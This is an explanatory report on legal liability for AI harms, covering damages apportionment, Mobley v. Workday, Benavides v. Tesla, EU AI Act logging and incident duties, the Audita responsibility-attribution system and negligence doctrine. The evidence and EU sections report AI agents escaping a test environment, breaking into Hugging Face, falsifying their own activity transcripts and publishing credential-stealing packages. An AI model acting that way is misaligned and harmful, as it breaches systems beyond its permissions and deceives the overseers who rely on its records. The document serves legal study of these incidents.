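Courts can sometimes hold people liable even without knowing who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court put the burden on each hunter to show that the pellet wasn't his, and held both liable when neither could.

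A court that finds several defendants liable for the same injury can divide the damages among them. In England, each defendant's share must be just and equitable given its responsibility for the damage. Judges consider both how blameworthy the defendant was and how much its conduct contributed.

Suppose a court awards £200,000 to the hospital patient who lost his hearing after his doctor followed an AI assistant's advice. It finds the hospital 60% responsible, the software company 25% and the model developer 15%. The split matters little to the patient if all three can pay, but suppose the software company has gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient loses £50,000. Under joint and several liability, he can demand the full £200,000 from the hospital, which can then ask the developer for a contribution. A court may divide the missing £50,000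 between the hospital and the developer in proportion to their shares, so that the hospital bears £40,000 of it and the developer £10,000.

| | Hospital | Software company | Model developer | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | £120,000 | £50,000 | £30,000 | £200,000 |
| Software company bankrupt, several liability | £120,000 | £0 | £30,000 | £150,000 |
| Software company bankrupt, joint and several liability | £160,000 | £0 | £40,000 | £200,000 |

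Joint and several liability protects the victim when one defendant goes bankrupt, because the other defendants must cover its share of the damages. This can be hard on a rich company with a small share of the fault, so many American states have restricted the rule.

Contracts can also change how much each party pays. Suppose the software company is solvent, but its contract with the hospital validly caps the hospital's recovery from it at £10,000. The patient still receives £200,000 if he claims it all from the hospital. The hospital then collects £10,000 from the software company and £30,000 from the developer, so it ends up paying £160,000, although the court put its share at £120,000.

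So the lawyer's reply is right about dividing damages but less convincing about establishing fault. In a negligence case, a court can apportion damages only among defendants who were at fault. Both hunters had been careless, but in the recruitment example a judge might decide that the employer and the model developer had each acted reasonably on what they knew. If the software company persuaded the judge that it had too, there would be no fault to divide. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes sharing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Judges already weigh much the same things when they apportion damages, but these are hard to establish when each company can see only its own part.

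### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether a company in the middle of such a chain is responsible for decisions its customers claim as their own. Workday sells personnel software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

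The remaining claims are about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Federal discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But these laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on that basis.

Before ruling, the court had asked the parties whether anyone would be liable if a vendor sold employers a service that it knew screened out all graduates of historically Black colleges. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the question. The employers might be unaware of the filter, and the vendor would say that it employed nobody. Lin answered by looking at what the software does. The maker of a spreadsheet is not liable if an employer uses it to filter out everyone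 over forty, but Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, but an employer cannot inspect how Workday's software arrives at a score. Chang replies that employers need only the right to control the software, which they keep because they can reconfigure the features, override a result or cancel the contract. The right to cancel proves little, since most customers can cancel most contracts, but the power to override individual rejections is closer to the control an employer has over a recruitment agency. Chang would also consider how much weight the software carries in practice, and would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost never ignore its recommendations, even though they are free to. A developer that publishes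 a model for anyone to download would not be an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it, so this theory would not make developers at the top of the chain responsible.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, including for applicants elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she let through another claim, similar to the invented warehouse case, that the software picks up signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Workday had argued that it could not be liable where its customer would not be, but the court held that an agent can be directly liable under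 California law for its own discriminatory conduct, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains.

Workday calls the claims false and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. According to HR Dive, it also challenged the age claim in January 2026, arguing that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them, so a court could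 only decide whether Workday had acted as an agent one job at a time. Workday is using the problem of many hands as a defence. This argument may also help the plaintiffs, because an employer that configures the software has more of the control that makes Workday its agent.

If Lin accepts the argument, each applicant may have to sue alone over one rejection, which few people could afford. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Workday says there is no evidence its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says the data disclosed in the case does not include applicants' ages. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

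## What evidence is left when a model causes harm?

The patient who lost his hearing and the woman the screening software rejected would both need evidence, most of which belongs to the companies they would be suing. Their lawyers would want to know why the model produced that output, and what the developer did and knew before release, including what it tested.

Working out who was at fault takes different evidence from explaining why a model gave a harmful answer, though people often treat the two as one question. Nobody may ever find out why the dosing assistant recommended the ordinary amount of gentamicin. But an investigator can use test plans, results and staff messages to find out whether the software company tested the assistant on patients with kidney disease, without understanding the model. Courts already do this with medicines. A judge can ask which trials a drug's maker ran and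 what it told doctors, even if nobody fully understands how the drug causes its side effects.

The documents may not be enough to win the case. If the company never ran the test, the patient may also have to show that the test would have revealed the problem. An expert can often check by running it now on the same version of the assistant. The expert would learn how often the assistant gets such doses wrong, though not why.

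### What each kind of evidence can establish

An activity log is an automatic record of what a system received and did, and when. The hospital's log might show that the assistant had the patient's kidney results and that the doctor approved the dose four seconds after seeing it. For an AI agent, the log would also list the commands it ran and the websites it visited. An investigator can use the log to reconstruct the order of events, but not to learn why the model made its choices or whether the developer was careful.

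Logs can also be wrong, particularly if the system under investigation can alter them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some of them falsified the transcripts of their own activity, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026). Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark of failures in teams of AI agents, on which the best automated judges identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

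With a preserved copy of the model, an expert could experiment by giving the assistant the same patient record with healthy kidney results. If the recommended dose stayed the same, the kidney results probably made no difference to it. Most investigations will get no closer than this to explaining an output. The experiment requires the exact version of the model, its settings and the software company's instructions to it. Du and Chen could repeat a run exactly only when they controlled the model and processed one request at a time, because handling several requests together changes how the computer rounds numbers. If the model runs on a developer's own servers, an expert would have to repeat the experiment many times and report how often each answer came up.

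Test results are often the best evidence of what a developer knew, because they are dated. If a report from before the release gives a high error rate for kidney patients, the company can hardly claim that the problem was a surprise. A test plan that included such patients is also evidence if nobody ran the tests. However, good results don't prove that the system worked well on the wards, where patients and practices may differ from those in the test. Companies also have an incentive to test less, because testing produces documents that could be used against them.

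Internal messages can show how staff interpreted the results. An engineer may have warned that the assistant was unsafe for some patients, and a manager may have replied that the launch date was fixed. Such an exchange is strong evidence of what the company knew, but the engineer may have been wrong, and staff who expect lawsuits learn not to put concerns in writing. Claimants usually see these messages only if a court orders the company to disclose them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives courts that power in claims over defective products.

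Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The assistant might have written that the patient's kidney results were out of date and that it would ignore them, which would give the investigator something to check. But the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the dose, and it is becoming less reliable as a record because newer models can do more of their work without writing it down.

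Interpretability tools are meant to reveal that process directly. Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it handles a text and look for patterns that correspond to ideas, such as kidney failure. They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern and see whether the answer changes. Such a test might show that the assistant's internal patterns represented the man's kidney failure but had little effect on the dose.

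As of late 2026, these tools give only partial explanations of large models. A researcher who finds one pattern that affected the dose hasn't ruled out others, and the pattern's label may not be quite accurate. The defendant's expert could use another method and reach a different explanation, and the judge would have no agreed error rate for comparing them. Both experts would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which developers of commercial models normally don't share. For now, such findings can support other evidence but can't prove on their own why a model gave a particular answer. Even a perfect tool wouldn't show whether the company had tested for the error.

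### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a car crash in Florida shows what can happen when the defendant holds the records. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo. He said he was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

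After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs data from its sensors and software into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car detected and where it planned to go. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla gave them camera footage and some logs but said it had never received the snapshot. A year later, it told the court it had nothing more.

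In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and then hired a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas. According to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, he worked from a copy of the data and within minutes found key crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. The car had then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database as well. Tesla conceded that the data had been on its servers all along.

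The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence and asked the court to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat the car's defect as proved. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused both requests in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, and the plaintiffs now had it three months before the trial. She called the lapse a "negligent failure" and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data. The penalty was mild, and Tesla might have faced none if the plaintiffs had not found the snapshot themselves.

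Both sides then relied on the recovered data. In the video, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through them. The plaintiffs argued that it should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that he would have had plenty of time to react if he had been looking. At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds, although an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road sooner.

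In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the couple's losses at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla owed only its share of that, about $42.6 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant at the trial.

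The plaintiffs did not have to explain why the software planned that path, because their case rested on three features that Tesla had chosen to leave out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues for Tesla, lists them: the car did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, had no camera to check that they were paying attention, and did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that McGee overrode the car's safety systems by pressing the accelerator, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. A jury can decide what a manufacturer should have done without knowing how the software worked.

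Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla's appeal is still pending. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' data and he could not recover a snapshot from a similar crash today.

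### What the EU requires companies to record and report

Legislators can require companies to keep records before anybody sues. The EU's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that investigators can trace what they did. The companies that supply and use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it.

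Six months is a short time in litigation. Benavides Leon's family sued almost two years after the crash, and the plaintiffs began asking for the snapshot two years after that. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them long before then, unless it already had a duty to preserve them for an investigation or an expected lawsuit.

In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the logging duty, which Du and Chen describe as already in force. The high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

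The Act's duty to report serious incidents already applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, has required them to keep records of any serious incident and report it "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

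Lawyers disagree about which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition covers an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems used for a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Herbosch points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that damages only data or software might not count. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding.

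OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face but filed no formal report about an earlier incident. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that there was no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). A developer that reads the definition narrowly can therefore leave the regulator to learn about an attack from somebody else.

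It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch argues that the incident was still reportable because agents running on a publicly released model also took part, and that the report then had to cover every model that played a significant role. An attack by internal models alone might not be reportable, even if it did the same harm.

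The AI Office can also request information on its own initiative. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had formally requested information from both companies about incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems, after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

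A report to the AI Office records what the developer knew on a certain date, which could matter in a later lawsuit if the claimant can obtain it, but it is not an admission of wrongdoing. Because the developer writes the report, investigators also need the original evidence. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. LawAI, a research institute that also published Herbosch's article, wants California to amend its reporting law to require that evidence of an incident be preserved for five years.

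### Audita

Du and Chen argue that ordinary logs, which engineers keep for finding bugs, will not survive a dispute over liability. It may be impossible to establish who wrote an entry, whether the entries are in the right order or whether some are missing. Their system, Audita, is designed for groups of AI agents, robots and people who send one another instructions. It works as follows:

1. Every message carries its sender's digital signature, the messages it responds to and the effect it should have.
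2. A recorder seals the messages in batches, so that anyone can detect a later change.
3. After an accident, the program works backwards from the harm and discards commands whose effects never reached it.
4. It looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, and reruns the events without them to check.
5. It reports separately whether each participant had a duty, whether they breached it and whether they helped cause the harm.

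Suppose two agents each order a robot arm to move, and either order alone would have injured a worker. A test that removes one order at a time would clear both agents, because the worker would still be injured. Audita gives each cause a score of 1/(*x* + *w*), where *x* is the number of messages that would all have to change to prevent the harm, and *w* is the number of other facts held fixed in the comparison. Here both orders would have to change and no other facts need to be held fixed, so each agent scores ½. A supervisor who should have sent a stop command but didn't can also receive a score.

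The scores are not shares of responsibility and need not add up to 1. This avoids the contradiction in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, which assumes a total of 1, but it also means a court could not use the scores directly to divide damages.

In one experiment, Du and Chen had teams of language models solve maths problems and introduced faults into the teams' work. They then measured the error in each method's account of responsibility, where zero is perfect. The error was 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit, 0.159 for the version of Audita that was not given the right answers, and 0.223 for the best rival method, which beat Audita when the team ran on the weakest of three models. In 138 of the 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared causal responsibility with one whose duty was to combine the team's answers correctly, so naming a single culprit would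 have left out one of them.

The other experiment used simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. Audita assigned responsibility correctly in every case. In 300 further cases where no one was responsible, it assigned no blame, but the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. An investigator who relies on a chatbot to read the logs and decide who was at fault therefore risks blaming someone who was not responsible.

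Audita's perfect score mainly shows that it applies its theory of causation properly, because the correct answers came from the same theory. Du and Chen haven't tried it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use. Audita also cannot detect instructions that participants exchange outside the record. With only ordinary logs that it could not rerun, it identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than the language models.

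The results also depend on which duties someone registered beforehand. When Du and Chen changed the standard of conduct but kept the facts the same, findings of fault changed in about 70% of cases. For the hospital's assistant, someone would first have to register a duty to adjust doses for patients with kidney disease, and a company that thought to do that would probably have tested for it too. Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make honest mistakes, no auditor working from the record alone can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

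## Can a victim prove negligence when no one can explain the model?

The patient who lost his hearing can win a negligence case without explaining the model. As in every negligence claim, he must prove duty, breach, causation and foreseeable harm to the standard of "more likely than not". Opacity affects each requirement differently, and at one point it helps him.

The fullest guidance for England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. Judges don't have to follow it, but according to Burges Salmon, courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

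### Duty of care

A doctor owes her patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI. Companies further up the supply chain are less certain to owe him one. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the Legal Statement, gives the example of a company that makes a tool for reading medical scans, which may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. On this approach, opacity can count against the company. A doctor who cannot see why the dosing assistant recommended a dose is less able to catch a mistake, so its maker has more reason to take care.

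A company can be liable to a patient even when a doctor stands between them. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, highlights *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), which the Legal Statement cites. A breast implant ruptured, and its maker had not adequately warned surgeons of the danger. The Supreme Court of Canada found the maker liable to the patient, who did not have to prove that her surgeon would have passed a warning on.

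The developer of a general-purpose model is harder to hold liable. The Taskforce thinks such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that it could not foresee or that nobody had tested sufficiently, but may owe one where both the use and the harm were foreseeable. Mandagere connects this with *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit over Mr Raine's suicide. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents about them. OpenAI says that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee people confiding in ChatGPT, because it offers the chatbot directly to the public.

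In the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty, sometimes before a jury hears any evidence. American lawyers have argued about what the judge should consider at this stage since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). In that case, a railway guard accidentally knocked loose a package of fireworks, and the explosion injured a woman standing some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone in her position. The dissenting judge would have left foreseeability to the jury, as part of deciding whether the negligence was a close enough cause of the injury.

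State courts still disagree about how to treat foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on AI agents by a researcher affiliated with LawAI, describes three approaches. Oregon courts effectively presume at this stage that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume it too, but strong policy reasons can defeat the presumption. New York courts examine the facts of each case closely before they recognise a duty.

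Abungu imagines a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and he dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that the error came from an odd interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer could have anticipated. The judge might then dismiss the case before anyone asked what the developer had tested. Abungu wants these courts to treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment (pursuing something people did not intend) or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty of care. Where courts already presume a duty, he would let them set it aside only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The patient's family would reach a jury, but they would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

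His proposal covers only personal injury, and negligence law generally protects people better against injury than against financial loss. In England, someone with a purely financial loss usually has to show that the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. The woman whose job application the screening software rejected would find that hard to show against a model developer she had never heard of.

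In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main legal basis for governing general-purpose models, but would narrow this difference by having courts widen the duty of care. A developer would owe a duty to avoid financial or emotional injury when its model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. Suppose an AI agent tricks a pensioner into moving her savings into a worthless investment. A human adviser who did this would be committing fraud. If the developer itself deceived nobody and made her no promises, she might have no claim against it under present law. Under Ramakrishnan's rule she could sue it for negligence, but not if the agent had merely given her a poor forecast.

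### Breach and the Learned Hand formula

Once there is a duty, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done to fulfil it. The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody aboard. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of an accident without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, *P* has to be the reduction in that probability.

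Suppose a developer could spend another two months testing a model before release. The test would cost $50 million, including the cost of the delay, and would make a $20 billion disaster less likely. (All these figures are invented.)

| Cut in the chance of disaster | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the test | Is skipping it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentage points | $120 million | $50 million | Yes |
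| 0.25 percentage points | $50 million | $50 million | Break-even |
| 0.2 percentage points | $40 million | $50 million | No |

A shipping insurer can use years of accident records to estimate how often barges break loose. A new model has no such record, and engineers cannot work out its failure rate from its design as they might for a bridge. One expert witness could reasonably estimate the probability of failure at 0.6 percent and another at 0.2 percent, and the verdict depends on which estimate the jury accepts. If the jury cannot choose between them, the developer wins because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, and the victim goes uncompensated unless a court adjusts the rules.

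This is hard to defend when the developer could have found out more. Suppose that before release it saw a 10% chance that the test would cut the risk by 0.6 points and a 90% chance that it would cut it by only 0.2. The average is 0.24 points, worth $48 million, so on these beliefs it could reasonably skip a $50 million test. But suppose a $2 million pilot study would have shown which figure was right. One time in ten, the study would have led the developer to run a test worth $70 million more than it cost. The study was therefore worth $7 million on average, and failing to run it was negligent by Hand's formula. The plaintiff can then argue about the cost of finding out, which is easier to establish than the probability itself.

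In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman claimed for hearing loss. Nobody could say how loud the noise on the ships had been, because his employer should have measured it and hadn't. Because of that failure, the English Court of Appeal judged the evidence for his claim generously and the employer's critically. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests doing the same where a company should have recorded what went into its AI system and didn't. The reasoning would also apply to a developer that skipped a safety test it should have run.

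It is fair to hold the developer responsible for not understanding its model if it could have found out more at reasonable cost, since the victim had no way to do so. If no affordable study would have helped, the argument is weaker, and making the developer pay anyway comes close to liability without fault.

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their models and disclosing what they find. Treating a developer's failure to run a study as negligence weakens the incentive not to investigate but does not remove it, because someone has to discover that the study was worth running. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules would be enough, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating.

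Few trials would involve calculations like these. The Taskforce expects courts to rely on expert evidence and industry guidance, and to examine how the defendant chose and tested its model. Following industry custom is not a complete defence, and Abungu points out that American courts have sometimes found a whole industry's custom too lax.

Opacity can either help or weaken a hospital's or law firm's defence. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports that the drafters expected courts to recognise that a professional can do only so much to check an unpredictable system. In other cases, they expected courts to find that the professional should not have used AI at all. The final statement, published after that draft, adds that a radiologist could be negligent for not using a system that would have detected a cancer. If the dosing assistant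 made far fewer mistakes than doctors, a hospital might therefore have trouble defending a refusal to use it.

### Foreseeing the exact failure or the general kind

Foreseeability comes up again when a court decides whether the defendant should pay for this particular injury. The developer will describe the event in detail, as an assistant recommending the ordinary dose of one drug for a patient whose kidney results it had, which makes the injury sound like a freak accident. The patient will say more generally that a machine that recommends doses recommended a bad one, which makes the injury sound inevitable.

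English courts usually prefer the broader description in cases of physical injury. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him severely. The workers could have foreseen a burn from a lamp but not an explosion. The House of Lords still found for the boy because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury.

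No fixed rule determines how broadly a court should describe the kind of accident that had to be foreseeable, however. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a workman. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody then knew that the cover would cause an eruption. The Court of Appeal treated a splash and an eruption as different kinds of accident, so the workman lost.

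American courts ask whether the injury was the same general kind of harm that was foreseeable. Abungu cites a case in which a collision derailed an engine and sent it round a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. The court called the injury foreseeable. Abungu also discusses the legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, who both think that foreseeing the general kind of harm should be enough in AI cases too. Others doubt that judges will agree on how broadly to define that kind of harm.

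In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee argued that opacity defeats these tests. An AI model can find patterns in more data than any person could read, and base its decisions on relationships among too many variables for anyone to picture. Bathaee doubted that a reasonable person could foresee what a model will do if its builders cannot. He saw a similar problem with intent. A trading program told only to make money may learn to manipulate the market. The law on market manipulation often requires an intention to manipulate, even if no person intended the program to do so.

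Bathaee's argument about intent is stronger than his argument about foreseeability. Someone can know that a program might do something illegal without intending it, but knowing that a dosing assistant will sometimes get doses wrong may be all the foresight that negligence law requires. To keep opacity from excusing everyone, Bathaee proposed a sliding scale. Courts would relax the tests of intent and causation for people who let an opaque system act without supervision, and keep the ordinary tests where the system was transparent or a human was supervising it.

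Abungu argues that developers chose opacity and so should not benefit from it. Engineers define a problem by its inputs and outputs and leave everything else out. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. In the same way, the developers of a neural network specify a measure of accuracy and leave the method to training. They could have used decision trees or written rules, which people can follow, but these tend to be less accurate or harder to scale. Abungu calls such decisions abstraction choices. He answers the objection that companies spend heavily on interpretability by saying they treat it as secondary to performance.

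His argument applies well to the dosing assistant, because a conventional program with a rule about kidney function could have done that part of the job. It is less convincing for a general-purpose language model, since no one knows how to build one out of readable rules. Its developer could choose only whether to make the model and whom to let use it. Deciding to go ahead is still a choice to take a risk, but it doesn't show that the developer was careless.

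The Taskforce accepts that a claim might fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong. This is consistent with *Hughes*, because a careful company is not negligent merely because the kind of injury was foreseeable.

### Quoine v B2C2

When a program acts by itself, a court may have to decide whose knowledge to examine. The leading case is about contracts between two trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore on which a company called B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017 a fault cut off the exchange's own software from outside price data. B2C2's program could not find enough orders to calculate a price, so it used a price its programmer had set in advance, ten bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software sold some customers' bitcoin to B2C2 at this price, and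 Quoine reversed the trades when it found out.

B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, which in this kind of case required B2C2 to have known that the other side was mistaken about the price. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if the data failed, and had not expected to profit from someone else's error, so Quoine lost on this point. The one dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

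The majority's approach works when a programmer has chosen the response. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output, and the programmer had typed in the price himself, but nobody typed in the gentamicin dose. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce cites the case when it discusses how to judge care in machine learning, and suggests focusing on the data the developers supplied and how they tested the outputs. Those are human decisions, though different people may have chosen the data, designed the tests and approved the release.

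A court deciding negligence also considers more knowledge than the court in *Quoine* did, because what the defendant should have known counts. A developer that receives complaints about doses a month after release has to respond to them, whatever its engineers believed during training. Whether any of those engineers could be personally negligent is a separate question.

### Would care have prevented the injury?

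The patient must also prove that he would probably have kept his hearing if the defendant had taken proper care. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous doses to 4 in every 100 kidney patients, and proper testing would have led the company to cut this to 1 in 100. Three of every four patients it injured would then have avoided injury. Without better evidence about his own case, he has a 75% chance of being one of them, which is enough. If testing would have cut the rate only to 3 in 100, his chance is 25% and he loses, even though the company was just as careless.

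Experiments on the model may give better evidence than these averages, and A&O Shearman mentions simulations that vary the guardrails as well as the inputs. If the patient complains that the company left out an automatic kidney check, his expert can add one and see whether it stops the dose. A lawyer who can choose between complaints would do better to allege a missing check or warning than a flaw in the training, because the effect of the omission is much easier to show.

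The draft of the Legal Statement distinguished missing evidence from a limit on what anyone can know. A deleted log, for example, is missing evidence, and a court can respond as the court did in *Keefe*. A California court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Abungu cites. A man and his son had drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard and no witnesses. The court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

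Logs and experiments may be unable to show what a properly trained model would have done. The nearest English precedent is *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), about workers who developed a cancer after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show which exposure was responsible, but the House of Lords allowed the workers to recover damages from any employer who had materially increased their risk. Under such a rule, the patient with a 25% chance might win. The Taskforce says only that the opacity of AI might lead a court to approach causation differently, and courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury. They would have good reason to be cautious, because the only exposures before the court in *Fairchild* were caused by employers' negligence, while a dosing assistant makes some errors even when everyone has been careful.

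When several companies were careless, the patient may not have to prove that any one of them would have prevented the damage by taking care. According to Mandagere, the patient could succeed against a company that materially contributed to the damage, if the damage would not have happened without the wrongdoers' combined conduct. This could help when the software company used poor data and the hospital skipped its usual checks.

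A developer might argue that the model's own behaviour intervened between the developer's carelessness and the injury. The draft compared this to an act of God, such as a freak storm, which can relieve a careless person of liability, but predicted that courts would be slow to accept the comparison. The final statement compares an autonomous system to a child. Courts do not usually excuse a careless adult because a child then did something deliberate, and they probably would not excuse a developer because its model acted independently.

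### Inferring fault from what the model did

Ramakrishnan's other proposed reform is a malfunction doctrine, modelled on one in American product liability law. If a model behaved much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

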